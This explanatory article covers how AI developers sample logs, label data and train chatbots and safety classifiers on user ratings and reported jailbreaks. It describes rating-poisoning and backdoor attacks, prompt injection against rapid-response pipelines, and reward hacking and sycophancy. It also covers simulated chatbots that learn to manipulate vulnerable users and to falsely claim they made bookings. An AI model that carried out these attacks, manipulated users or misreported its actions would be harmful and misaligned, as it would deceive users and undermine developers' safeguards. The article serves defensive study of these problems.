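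The estimated total is less reliable than this success suggests. Each attack found among the near misses counts as 2.5 in the estimate, but each one found in the rest counts as 487, and reviewers have only about a 12% chance of finding any there. Roughly seven audits in eight would therefore give an estimate near 120 missed attacks, and most of the others would give one near 600. The average over many audits is correct, but a team that runs only one will probably underestimate the total.

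Pinterest uses this method every day. It chooses items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that every item could be chosen. Over a year, this raised the share of violating items in its samples by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy, compared with choosing by views alone.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated how heavily sampling should rely on the score. Using the plain score narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 46%. Raising it to the fourth power, which filled the sample almost entirely with high-scoring items, made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. When they made the score worse at separating harmful from harmless items, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the range widened by up to 63%. Jailbreaks are a harder test because attackers may write them to get a low score.

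### Active learning at OpenAI in 2022

A team that wants a better classifier rather than an accurate count can use *active learning*, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. OpenAI's 2022 moderation system is an early example, described in unusual detail. The company took a large random sample of its traffic, masked personal information and scored everything with its latest classifier. People then labelled some examples chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

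In an experiment, about 40% of the examples chosen this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Hateful threats, the rarest category, made up 0.67% of the chosen examples, about 22 times their 0.03% share of the random sample. After three rounds of roughly 2,000 new examples each, the classifier given chosen examples had improved more in every category than the one given random examples.

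The classifier may give a new jailbreak a score near 0, so selecting examples with high scores or scores near 0.5 would miss it. Only the random part of the sample can catch such attacks. A team that drops the random part because it turns up few harmful examples would lose its only protection against them.

Another option is a second detector with different weaknesses. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, built one that starts from the model's reply. If the reply looks harmful, the detector replaces the request inside the prompt with ten other harmful requests and checks how many the model also answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, this detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the team's regularly retrained classifier missed 0.2%. But the detector caught some unfamiliar attacks that the classifier missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, because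 it raises too many false alarms to be used for retraining a classifier automatically.

### Red-team and synthetic examples

Developers can also fill gaps in the logs with examples they create. *Red-teamers*, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, can use techniques no user has tried yet, or play the part of customers whose traffic the developer can't keep. Language models can write examples of rare harms in bulk. Neither method requires anyone's private conversations, but the team has to think of each case first.

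OpenAI's 2022 results show how much synthetic data can contribute. Markov and colleagues tested classifiers on real traffic with a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a classifier ranks rare harmful texts above harmless ones:

| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| All of these plus 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic | 0.84 | 0.62 |

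Synthetic examples helped with hateful content, partly because OpenAI had designed many of them to correct a specific fault. Earlier versions of the classifier reacted to the mere mention of certain groups, so the team wrote matching pairs in which only the subject changed. For self-harm, almost all the improvement came from real traffic. The classifier got worse when the team added twice as many unchecked synthetic examples as it had labelled ones. Today's models write far better examples than GPT-3 did, so the size of these gaps is out of date, but they still cover only the cases that someone asks for.

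### Wrong labels and disagreeing reviewers

When attacks are this rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can produce more false attacks than real ones. Suppose the reviewers in the random audit wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as an attack. In 10,000 conversations, they would report about ten false attacks and two real ones. If the team added all twelve to the training set, five out of six would train the next classifier to block harmless requests.

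Dobi and colleagues give the general formula. If θ is the true rate of violations, *r* the share of violations that the labeller recognizes and *f* its false positive rate, then

measured rate = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

When the true violation rate is 0.1%, as in the invented log, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% makes the measured rate about twice the real one. Missing a tenth of the violations changes the result much less. Pinterest, which uses a language model for most of its labelling, therefore concentrates on reducing false positives.

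A team that knows both error rates can calculate the true rate as θ = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). Pinterest estimates the error rates by sending some of its daily sample to human reviewers. The correction doesn't identify which examples are mislabelled, so it doesn't help clean a training set.

To find those examples, OpenAI's 2022 team split its training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the labels in the other half. When the model's prediction differed from the label, the team marked the example as suspect. It then audited a portion of the suspect examples. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, reviewers relabelled all the suspect examples.

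The team also learned not to judge reviewers by how often they agreed with an auditor. Almost all the examples are harmless, so a reviewer who missed every violation would still agree nearly all the time. For each category, auditors instead checked ten examples that the reviewer had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored as more likely harmful than not. These checks find careless reviewers, but they would miss an attack that both the reviewer and the model had classified as harmless.

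Reviewers sometimes disagree because their instructions are vague. If the instructions don't say whether a violent scene in a novel counts as a threat, each reviewer has to decide. OpenAI held regular meetings about such cases and rewrote its instructions afterwards. At Pinterest, experts who examined the language model's false positives found that they were typically borderline under the policy and seldom plainly innocent.

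Adding reviewers doesn't always settle which label is right. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with 75% of an automated grader's judgements about factual claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more of the errors correctly than the people did. A developer that treated the human answers as the truth would have counted many of the grader's correct labels as mistakes.

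### Tests made of difficult cases

Developers can also select examples deliberately. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks in July 2025 because its models had become nearly perfect on the older safety test, which could no longer measure improvement. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model scored between 0.988 and 1.000 in every category of the old test, and between 0.803 and 0.989 on the new one, which consists of longer conversations resembling real use.

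The lowest of those scores, 0.803, is for threatening harassment. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the score doesn't mean that a fifth of real conversations on the subject end badly. The company now warns readers that its voice-model tests are "not prevalence weighted", meaning that they don't count each kind of conversation according to how often it occurs.

Choosing cases that the old model got wrong can also exaggerate the new model's improvement, because the test includes the old model's known failures but nobody has yet collected the conversations on which the new model will fail. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in a separate jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, where it expected earlier models to do worse because the prompts were designed to defeat them. The same effect may explain part of the improvement in voice conversations about illicit behaviour, where the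 score rose from 0.74 with the old model to 0.97 with GPT-Live-1.

To find out how often something happens to users, a developer needs a random sample. OpenAI took one to measure how often GPT-5 was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Unlike Production Benchmark scores, the results describe ordinary use. In early trials on real traffic, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

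Results on synthetic tests can also differ from results on real conversations. On invented voice prompts about emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 and the old model scored 0.72. On real conversations about the same subject, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the old model, 0.82 against 0.88, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous, and that some users repeatedly push the model. It uses both tests because the invented prompts cover rare situations that may hardly appear in the logs.

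### Public logs as a substitute

Outside researchers can't usually obtain a provider's traffic. Piet and colleagues write that testing on this traffic would measure a jailbreak detector most accurately, but that privacy restrictions rule it out. Many researchers use public collections instead. WildChat's contributors received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a website where visitors could try and compare chatbots in 2023.

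Public logs are good sources of realistic prompts, with the typos, odd requests and changes of subject that paid writers tend to leave out. They also let different teams test their classifiers on the same data. But the people who visit a free research site and agree to publication are not typical customers. Bank staff and attackers who want to keep a valuable new technique secret are unlikely to be among them. The share of attacks in a public log is therefore a poor estimate of the share in any company's traffic.

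Public labels need checking too. Piet and colleagues took their harmless examples from WildChat, but first they ran the prompts through another model, read the 1,200 that produced harmful-looking replies, and found 54 jailbreaks. They would have missed any jailbreak that failed against that model, so a few may remain among the 19,650 prompts they kept as harmless. A team that uses WildChat for its harmless examples without this kind of check will train its classifier to let some jailbreaks through.

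Collections of known attacks took more work. The team started with 2,674 distinct prompts listed as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, which gathers prompts from forums and similar sites. Only about 940 met the team's definition of a jailbreak, a prompt that works with any harmful request. Many of the others were role-play scenes written for a single purpose, which might well belong in the training set of a different safety classifier.

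Old logs are also a poor guide to current attacks. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of their data from early 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

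## Learning from users' ratings and reports: one user, many users and coordinated groups

The reviewers who wrote the labels described so far had instructions, and auditors could check their work. Users also label replies when they click thumbs up, thumbs down or a report button. These labels are free for the developer and show what people like, but nobody tells users what a good reply is, and some rate dishonestly. *Preference tuning* trains a model to make replies people rated well more likely and replies they rated badly less likely, so a mistaken or dishonest rating can change how the model answers everyone.

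### How a rating changes a model

Developers can train on ratings in two ways. They can train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate a reply, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Or they can train the chatbot directly on the ratings, as a 2024 method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does. KTO needs only a thumbs up or down on a single reply. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same prompt, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies generally don't get such comparisons for free.

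Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the *loss*. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, give the KTO loss as

L(θ) = average of [ 1 − σ( *f* · β · ( *r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀(*x*) ) ) ]

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log( πθ(*y* | *x*) / πref(*y* | *x*) )

where the average runs over all the rated replies and

- *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, and *f* is the rating: 1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down;
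- θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and πθ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*;
- πref(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training;
- *r* measures how much more likely the reply has become, and is 0 if nothing has changed;
- *z*₀(*x*) is the average of *r* over the replies the model would now give to *x*, which measures how far it has drifted on that prompt overall;
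- β sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes (0.1 in the experiments below);
- σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model gives a certain short reply 20% of the time. Before training, *r* and *z*₀ are both 0, so the loss is 0.5 whatever the rating. If training doubles the reply's probability to 40%, and the other replies shrink in proportion, *r* is 0.69 and *z*₀ is 0.10. The loss is then about 0.485 for a thumbs up and 0.515 for a thumbs down. Because training reduces the loss, it raises the reply's probability after a thumbs up and lowers it after a thumbs down. The formula doesn't depend on whether the reply is true or who rated it.

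### What one user can do

A chatbot's replies are generated partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Users can't write the replies themselves, but they can repeat a prompt until the model produces one the developer doesn't want, then give it a thumbs up. Training on that rating makes the reply more likely in future.

Hillel and colleagues tested how much someone could achieve this way. Their attacker writes prompts that draw out a false reply some of the time, because ratings can't strengthen a reply that never appears and add little to one that always does. The prompts produced the false reply in 43% of attempts with GPT-5, which the team tested but did not train. The rates were 47% for Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% for Zephyr-7B, both small open models.

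The main experiment trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated replies. Of these, 200 came from the simulated attacker, who upvoted false claims about invented animals, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. On new questions with one true and one false answer, Zephyr chose the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% with a stronger version of the attack and 97% when the attacker could also write the replies. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

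Choosing at random between two answers would produce the false one half the time. The weaker attack therefore removed Zephyr's preference for the true answer but created little preference for the false one.

The team found that thousands of honest ratings gave little protection against a smaller number of dishonest ones, although developers often assume the honest ones will drown them out. The test used false financial news, which the model chose 34% of the time before training. After training with 1,000 poisoned examples, it chose the false news 85% of the time when there were 2,000 clean examples and 73% of the time when there were 10,000. (The paper's text describes the last mixture as 1 to 100, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples.) The clean ratings probably helped so little because they concerned other subjects, and an honest rating of a recipe doesn't correct a false claim about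 the stock market.

The 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis* adds open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. On these questions, the poisoning mostly failed to make Zephyr state the false facts. Its answers reverted to what it had learned before, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it repeated the false claims in 16% of its answers.

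In the insecure code test, the attacker rated up programs that skip a standard check on whether a website is genuine, and 200 poisoned examples were enough to make Zephyr omit the check in 60% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to make it treat a new claim as true. This result should worry safety teams more than the one with invented animals, since most models can already give a bad answer to a risky question.

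The new version also includes a test of *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The reported effect was 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but KTO's effect was much larger, at 51% to 65%, so the choice of training method seems to matter a lot.

These experiments don't show that one person could do the same to ChatGPT. The team used small models and put the poisoned examples straight into the training set, without any of the filters a company might use. A tenth of the ratings is also a large share for one user of a popular service, although the financial news results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the share. The attacker's prompts contain the false wording, so one obvious filter would drop ratings on replies that mostly copy text from the user's prompt.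 That would catch this attack, but not every attack of the same kind.

*PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models against poisoned preference data and found that size alone did not make them more resistant. The benchmark gives the attacker more control than a user has, as does Wang, Wu and colleagues' *RLHFPoison*, in which the attacker is one of the people who rank replies for the developer.

### Poisoning without ratings

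A developer that ignores every thumbs up and thumbs down could still be vulnerable if it uses people's prompts for training. Usually, the user contributes only the prompt. The model writes a reply, a reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that attackers can plant a backdoor using only prompts. Reward models mistakenly give some abusive replies high scores. The attackers look for prompts that lead to such replies and contain a chosen word, such as a politician's name. Training then rewards the model for being abusive when that word appears, but the model behaves normally without it.

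The team poisoned 1% of the prompts. On Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the toxicity of replies to prompts containing the word rose by between 26.5% and 226.9%, depending on how the attackers had made the prompts. The largest increase was from 0.078 to 0.254 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even that model was far from giving abusive replies every time. The reward models were simple classifiers of toxicity or sentiment, which are probably easier to fool than a large developer's own reward models.

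Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten attackers could supply the 1% of prompts. They assume that each attacker contributes about 38 prompts, the average in an early OpenAI project, and that the developer trains on 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. Supplying 1% would be harder if the developer drew on millions of conversations. Checking users' ratings for signs of manipulation would not stop this attack, because the misleading score comes from the developer's own reward model.

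### Hearts at Meta

Honest ratings can distort a model too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the Meta AI chatbot. Users could put a heart on a reply they loved, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. Meta's researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart, then trained a version of Llama with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

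Meta tested the result by randomly assigning users to different versions. Giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. The replies also became more cheerful. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model learned to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often put a heart on a friendly goodbye. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

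Training on hearts also weakened safety, because people rarely love a reply that refuses their request. As a result, the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. They left most of the data unfiltered, including examples from users who rated in bad faith, and relied on the separate safety reward to balance it. Both versions trained on hearts still scored somewhat worse on safety than the version without them.

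Hearts are also a highly selective sample. They cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the chatbot. Training on them therefore uses feedback from people who treat the chatbot as a companion to shape how it answers everyone else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

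OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and had changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

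In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that the ratings can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the problem, but it did not blame them alone. It published no experiment that removed the new ratings signal and kept the other changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Among other things, this trial measured thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that measure.

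Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good metrics, released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release.

Later research suggests that the underlying preference extends beyond ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort people's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of being persecuted. Among conversations that people had submitted as feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of such influence got a thumbs up more often than average.

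The researchers compared different conversations, so they can't say whether the same people would have disliked a franker reply. They also found that a reward model trained for honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the riskier reply higher in artificial examples, so a developer can't assume that such a model will correct for what users like.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Flattery that reaches everyone is easy to notice, as OpenAI found within days. Williams and colleagues studied a case in which only a few users reward bad behaviour. They call these users "gameable", meaning that a model can get good ratings from them by harmful means. For example, someone who wants to start using a drug again might give a thumbs up to a chatbot that encourages them to.

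An invented example shows why a small group is enough. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that harmful encouragement raises their thumbs-up rate from 30% to 80% but cuts everyone else's from 50% to 10%.

| What the model does | Average rate of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 49.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.4% |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 50.6% |

The third model gets the best ratings, provided it can distinguish the two groups. In a test on real users, it would look like a modest improvement.

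Williams and colleagues produced this behaviour in simulations. They used one language model to play the users, trained another on the resulting ratings with KTO, and repeated the process with fresh conversations. In therapy-like chats where 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from clues in the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. In another simulation, a booking tool failed and users disliked being told, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking.

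The result resembles a backdoor, though no attacker planted it, and is just as hard to find. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests included no users of the kind it had learned to target.

The team tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the manipulation, although it improved scores on the public tests. Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better in some cases, but in the booking simulation the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of making them, which the filter did not recognize as harmful.

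All the users were simulated, and the simulations could be crude. For instance, the gameable users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible, though the researchers report that the effect remained without such hints. They also found similar behaviour in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but we can't tell from them how often it happens in a real product.

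### Groups that rate together

Users rate so few replies that a small group can supply a large share of the ratings. Meta's million training examples included 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million replies to collect at one heart per thousand replies. Suppose 50 people each put 200 hearts on replies that praise one product. Their 10,000 hearts would be on only 0.01% of the replies but make up about 9% of all the hearts, and they might be nearly all of the hearts on replies about that product. If a developer limits how much each account can contribute, such a group has to recruit more people or open more accounts.

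Discussions of coordinated attacks often begin with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist and other abusive messages. It is unclear whether users taught Tay to be racist. Many people concluded that they had, because Microsoft had advertised Tay as learning from its conversations, but many of its worst posts were phrases that users had asked it to repeat, which it could do without learning anything from them.

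Tay also gave offensive answers to people who had not asked it to repeat anything. It may have learned these from other users, or from the public data Microsoft used to build it. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked, but never published enough detail to show where the answers came from. To find out whether a chatbot has learned a phrase, a tester has to question it from an unconnected account, in a new conversation that doesn't contain the phrase.

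With current chatbots, by contrast, a conversation generally doesn't change the underlying model, and a rating has no effect on it until the developer next trains on the data, so a group could not turn ChatGPT abusive for everyone in an afternoon by talking to it. The delay gives the developer time to look for suspicious ratings, but any damage appears weeks or months later, when it is harder to trace.

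### False reports

Groups on social networks sometimes falsely report people or posts they dislike for breaking the rules, hoping the number of complaints will get them removed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found both opponents and supporters of generative AI discussing such tactics on Reddit. Some opponents described reporting AI-generated images as spam, while some supporters proposed reporting their critics to Reddit's administrators or voting together. Only five posts on each side described or proposed a concrete action.

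The tactic works differently against a chatbot because conversations are private, so a group can't usually report a stranger's chat. Its members can instead report the replies they receive. If they report harmless answers about abortion or a particular religion, for instance, a developer that trains on reports without checking them will teach its safety classifier to block the subject. If the developer does check them, the group can still waste reviewers' time.

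In the BlenderBot 3 data, reviewers judged 45.8% of the reported replies to be good. If a group had doubled the number of reports by falsely reporting good replies, that share would have risen to about 73%. Reading the 2,272 additional reports at a minute each would take one reviewer roughly a working week.

Meta and OpenAI have each described ordinary ratings changing how a model behaved with real users. There appears to be no public report of anyone deliberately changing a current chatbot through ratings or false reports, but such a campaign would be hard to tell apart from honest mistakes.

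Some people do want to damage AI models. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 Reddit posts that discussed or proposed actions against AI, and 4.6% of them involved data poisoning. Most of these were about data poisoning in general or about Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to web crawlers that collect training data. The study has no category for misleading ratings, but that is weak evidence that people don't try them. The researchers found the posts by searching for 46 known tools and actions, and they estimated that the search caught only about 2% of the actions that fitted none of their main categories. People can agree to click thumbs down without naming any tool, so the search would probably have missed their posts.

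## Turning reported attacks into classifier updates: speed, and the influence it gives attackers

A reported jailbreak can have far more influence than a dishonest rating, because safety teams use a language model to write many similar attacks and train the next classifier on them. This lets them block a new technique within hours, but the language model reads and imitates text that an attacker wrote.

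### From one caught attack to a new classifier

Peng and colleagues proposed this method, which they call *rapid response*, because defences meant to withstand every jailbreak kept failing, sometimes within hours of release. They accept that some attacks will succeed and try to block similar ones quickly.

The developer begins with a few *reference attacks*, real jailbreaks that it detected after they happened. Peng and colleagues assume that a person or a large model can recognize a harmful reply once the user has received it, even if the check is too slow or expensive to run while the chatbot is writing.

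A language model then writes *synthetic variants*, training examples that reword or extend a reference attack. In the 2024 experiments, the model summarized how the attack worked, then applied the technique to a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per technique. The team retrained a safety classifier on the variants, labelled harmful, and on ordinary WildChat queries, labelled harmless.

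Finally, the team measured how often attacks still succeeded. Familiar attacks used the same techniques on new requests, while unfamiliar attacks also changed the technique. For example, after giving a classifier examples of requests hidden in other codes, the team tested it on requests in Morse code.

The team tested six attack techniques against three chatbots. Training the classifier on just one example of each technique cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and that of unfamiliar ones more than 15-fold. Another method, in which a model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the retrained classifier learned more than the wording of the examples.

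Most of this improvement depended on the variants. With 1,000 variants per technique, about 1.3% of all attacks succeeded. When the team instead repeated the reference attacks to make a training set of the same size, about 12% did, so the gain must have come from variety. Using the strongest variant writer instead of the weakest cut the success rate by about 40%, though results did not improve steadily across the models in between.

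The classifier refused few additional harmless queries, but Peng and colleagues drew their harmless training and test queries from the same collection, WildChat. They acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection, so it may refuse more harmless queries in a company's own traffic. They also chose the unfamiliar attacks themselves, whereas real attackers would study the new classifier and look for attacks it still misses.

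Rapid response also can't undo the harm from the attacks that reveal a technique. It works better when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks than when one answer is enough. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it.

### How far Anthropic says it uses the method

Huang and colleagues write that production systems, such as Anthropic's, use rapid response. Anthropic describes its own practice more cautiously in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. There, the company says it "can use" language models to write variations on reported jailbreaks.

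Anthropic tested whether training a classifier on variants of past attacks would help it block later ones. It used about 16,000 prompts from a previous exercise in which outsiders had attacked its classifiers, split them by date, and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date makes the test more realistic, because the later prompts include any new methods the attackers had adopted. But the attackers were still targeting the old classifier, so the test can't show how they would have adapted to the new one.

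Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could add days. The update also raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would reduce the problem.

Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that it can "monitor and train on" approved hackers' jailbreak attempts. These hackers sign a confidentiality agreement, use a registered account, and can earn up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works on a wide range of questions. More than 100 take part in an average month. The report's section on rapid response no longer mentions variants. Anthropic also admits that jailbreaks it learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, so being able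 to build a classifier in under an hour doesn't guarantee a quick fix.

The clearest public example of a repair is the classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The classifier was ready within three weeks of the report reaching the US government. Anthropic has not said whether it used synthetic variants in the training.

Anthropic has confirmed that it tested variants on attacks from an organized exercise, and that it can train on approved hackers' attempts. It has not said that it writes variants of jailbreaks from ordinary users' conversations. *Rapid Poison* cites only the 2025 report for its claim, though its lead author, Huang, is also affiliated with Anthropic and may know more than the company has published.

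### How 18 submissions become 60 training examples

The model that writes variants has to read the reference attack, which makes it vulnerable to *prompt injection*, text that a model follows as if it were instructions from its operator. Huang and colleagues used prompt injection to make the model write harmless text of the attacker's choice, such as questions about law, instead of new jailbreaks.

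The pipeline labels everything the variant writer produces as harmful, on the assumption that the writer produces only jailbreaks. An attacker who can't change any labels can therefore still get harmless text into the training set labeled as harmful.

Checking that each submission is a real jailbreak doesn't prevent this, because the corrupted submissions pass the check. A judging model rated 97% of them as harmful, compared with 90% of the clean ones. It rated 88% of the corrupted submissions and 89% of the clean ones as pursuing their original harmful goal.

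In the experiments, the developer had 900 reference attacks, 300 from each of three techniques. The variant writer turned them into 3,000 variants, and the developer added 3,000 harmless WildChat queries. On average, each reference attack produced 3.33 variants, so the number of corrupted training examples is

18 corrupted references × 3.33 variants each ≈ 60

which is 1% of the 6,000 examples. The exact number ranges from 54 to 72, because the pipeline uses each reference three or four times. It is also an upper limit, since the injection sometimes fails.

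Writing variants doesn't increase the attacker's share of the harmful examples, because it multiplies everyone's submissions by the same factor. The 18 corrupted references are 6% of those for the one technique the attacker used and 2% of all references, and they supply 2% of the harmful examples. Their share of the whole training set is 1% only because harmless queries make up half of it.

The attacker benefits because safety teams have so few reference attacks to work from. If the developer had written the same 3,000 variants from only 90 references, two corrupted ones would have been enough to supply more than 60 examples. The influence of a single submission therefore depends heavily on how early in an attack the developer responds:

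| Pipeline | Reference attacks | Harmful variants | Average per reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' experiments | 900 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Sangfor, for each new threat | at least 30 | about 2,000 before filtering | up to 67 |
| Peng and colleagues' one-example test | 1 per technique | up to 1,000 per technique | up to 1,000 |

Huang and colleagues warn in their closing statement that one submission can become "hundreds" of poisoned examples. In their own experiments it became three or four, but hundreds could be possible in a pipeline that responds to the first example it receives. Such a pipeline responds fastest, but it also gives a single stranger the most influence. A limit on submissions per account would not help much if one submission were enough.

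### Blocking a subject, a format or a competitor

By corrupting 1% of the training set, Huang and colleagues could make the classifier block almost any kind of harmless request they chose. They tested this on Meta's public classifier, Llama Guard 4, using Google's Gemini models to write the variants.

When the attack targeted multiple-choice questions, the retrained classifier marked 100% of harmless ones as harmful. The result was the same for JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Without poisoning, the false positive rate was close to zero for every format. A business whose software sends every prompt in JSON could find all its requests blocked, while people typing ordinary questions noticed nothing.

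The attack also worked on subjects:

| Targeted subject | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High school biology | 47% |

The average was 77.8% on targeted subjects and 4.7% on the others. Some of the damage spread to related subjects, which would make an attack easier to notice. Poisoning aimed at econometrics affected several other quantitative fields, but poisoning aimed at professional law stayed much closer to its target.

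The attack could also target product names. After poisoning aimed at ChatGPT, the classifier blocked 98% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT, but only 19% of those that mentioned Claude. The attacker could target queries this narrowly partly because the developer's harmless examples came from a public collection. Developers could make such targeting harder by keeping some of their harmless training data private.

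The evidence is less consistent for attacks that make a classifier flag harmless requests in general. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues report a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, but their main results show 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning. Any of these rates would make a classifier unusable, and its owner would surely notice.

The same weakness can also make a retrained classifier let harmful requests through, in up to 96% of cases in one test. These can include kinds of jailbreak it had just learned to catch.

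Nobody appears to have published a test of these attacks on a large developer's own safeguards, which can work quite differently. In January 2026, Anthropic described a design that first checks every exchange with a *probe*, a small detector that reads the chatbot's internal activity. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. If poisoning affected only that classifier, a harmless law question that passed the probe would never reach it. If the company trained both on the same corrupted data, the probe might not protect the question in this way.

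### Why a few bad examples can condemn a whole subject

Sixty wrong examples can outweigh thousands of correct ones because most of the correct examples have nothing to do with the targeted subject.

Suppose the 60 corrupted examples are all harmless law questions labeled "harmful", and only five of the 3,000 WildChat queries are about law. Then 60 of the 65 ordinary law questions in the training data, or 92%, are labeled "harmful". If the classifier marks every law question as harmful, it matches the labels on 60 of them and misses five, so training rewards it for doing so, although law has nothing to do with harm. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, because the classifier relies on an easy clue that happens to predict the labels.

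More harmless data helps only if it covers the subject the attacker targeted. Doubling the WildChat queries would add about five law questions and reduce the share of law examples labelled harmful from 92% to 86%. Adding 300 harmless law questions would reduce it to 16%. But the developer would have to know that law was the target, and an attacker could have chosen any subject, format or name. Real classifiers start with some knowledge of what law is, so they do more than count examples, but in the experiments this knowledge did not protect them.

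Honest reports can create the same kind of false link. People seeking help with biological weapons write about biology, so a classifier trained on their jailbreaks gets many harmful examples on the subject. If it gets few harmless ones, it may treat biology itself as a sign of harm. This would explain why false positives on biology questions rose in Anthropic's 2025 test, and why the company proposed adding harmless biology examples.

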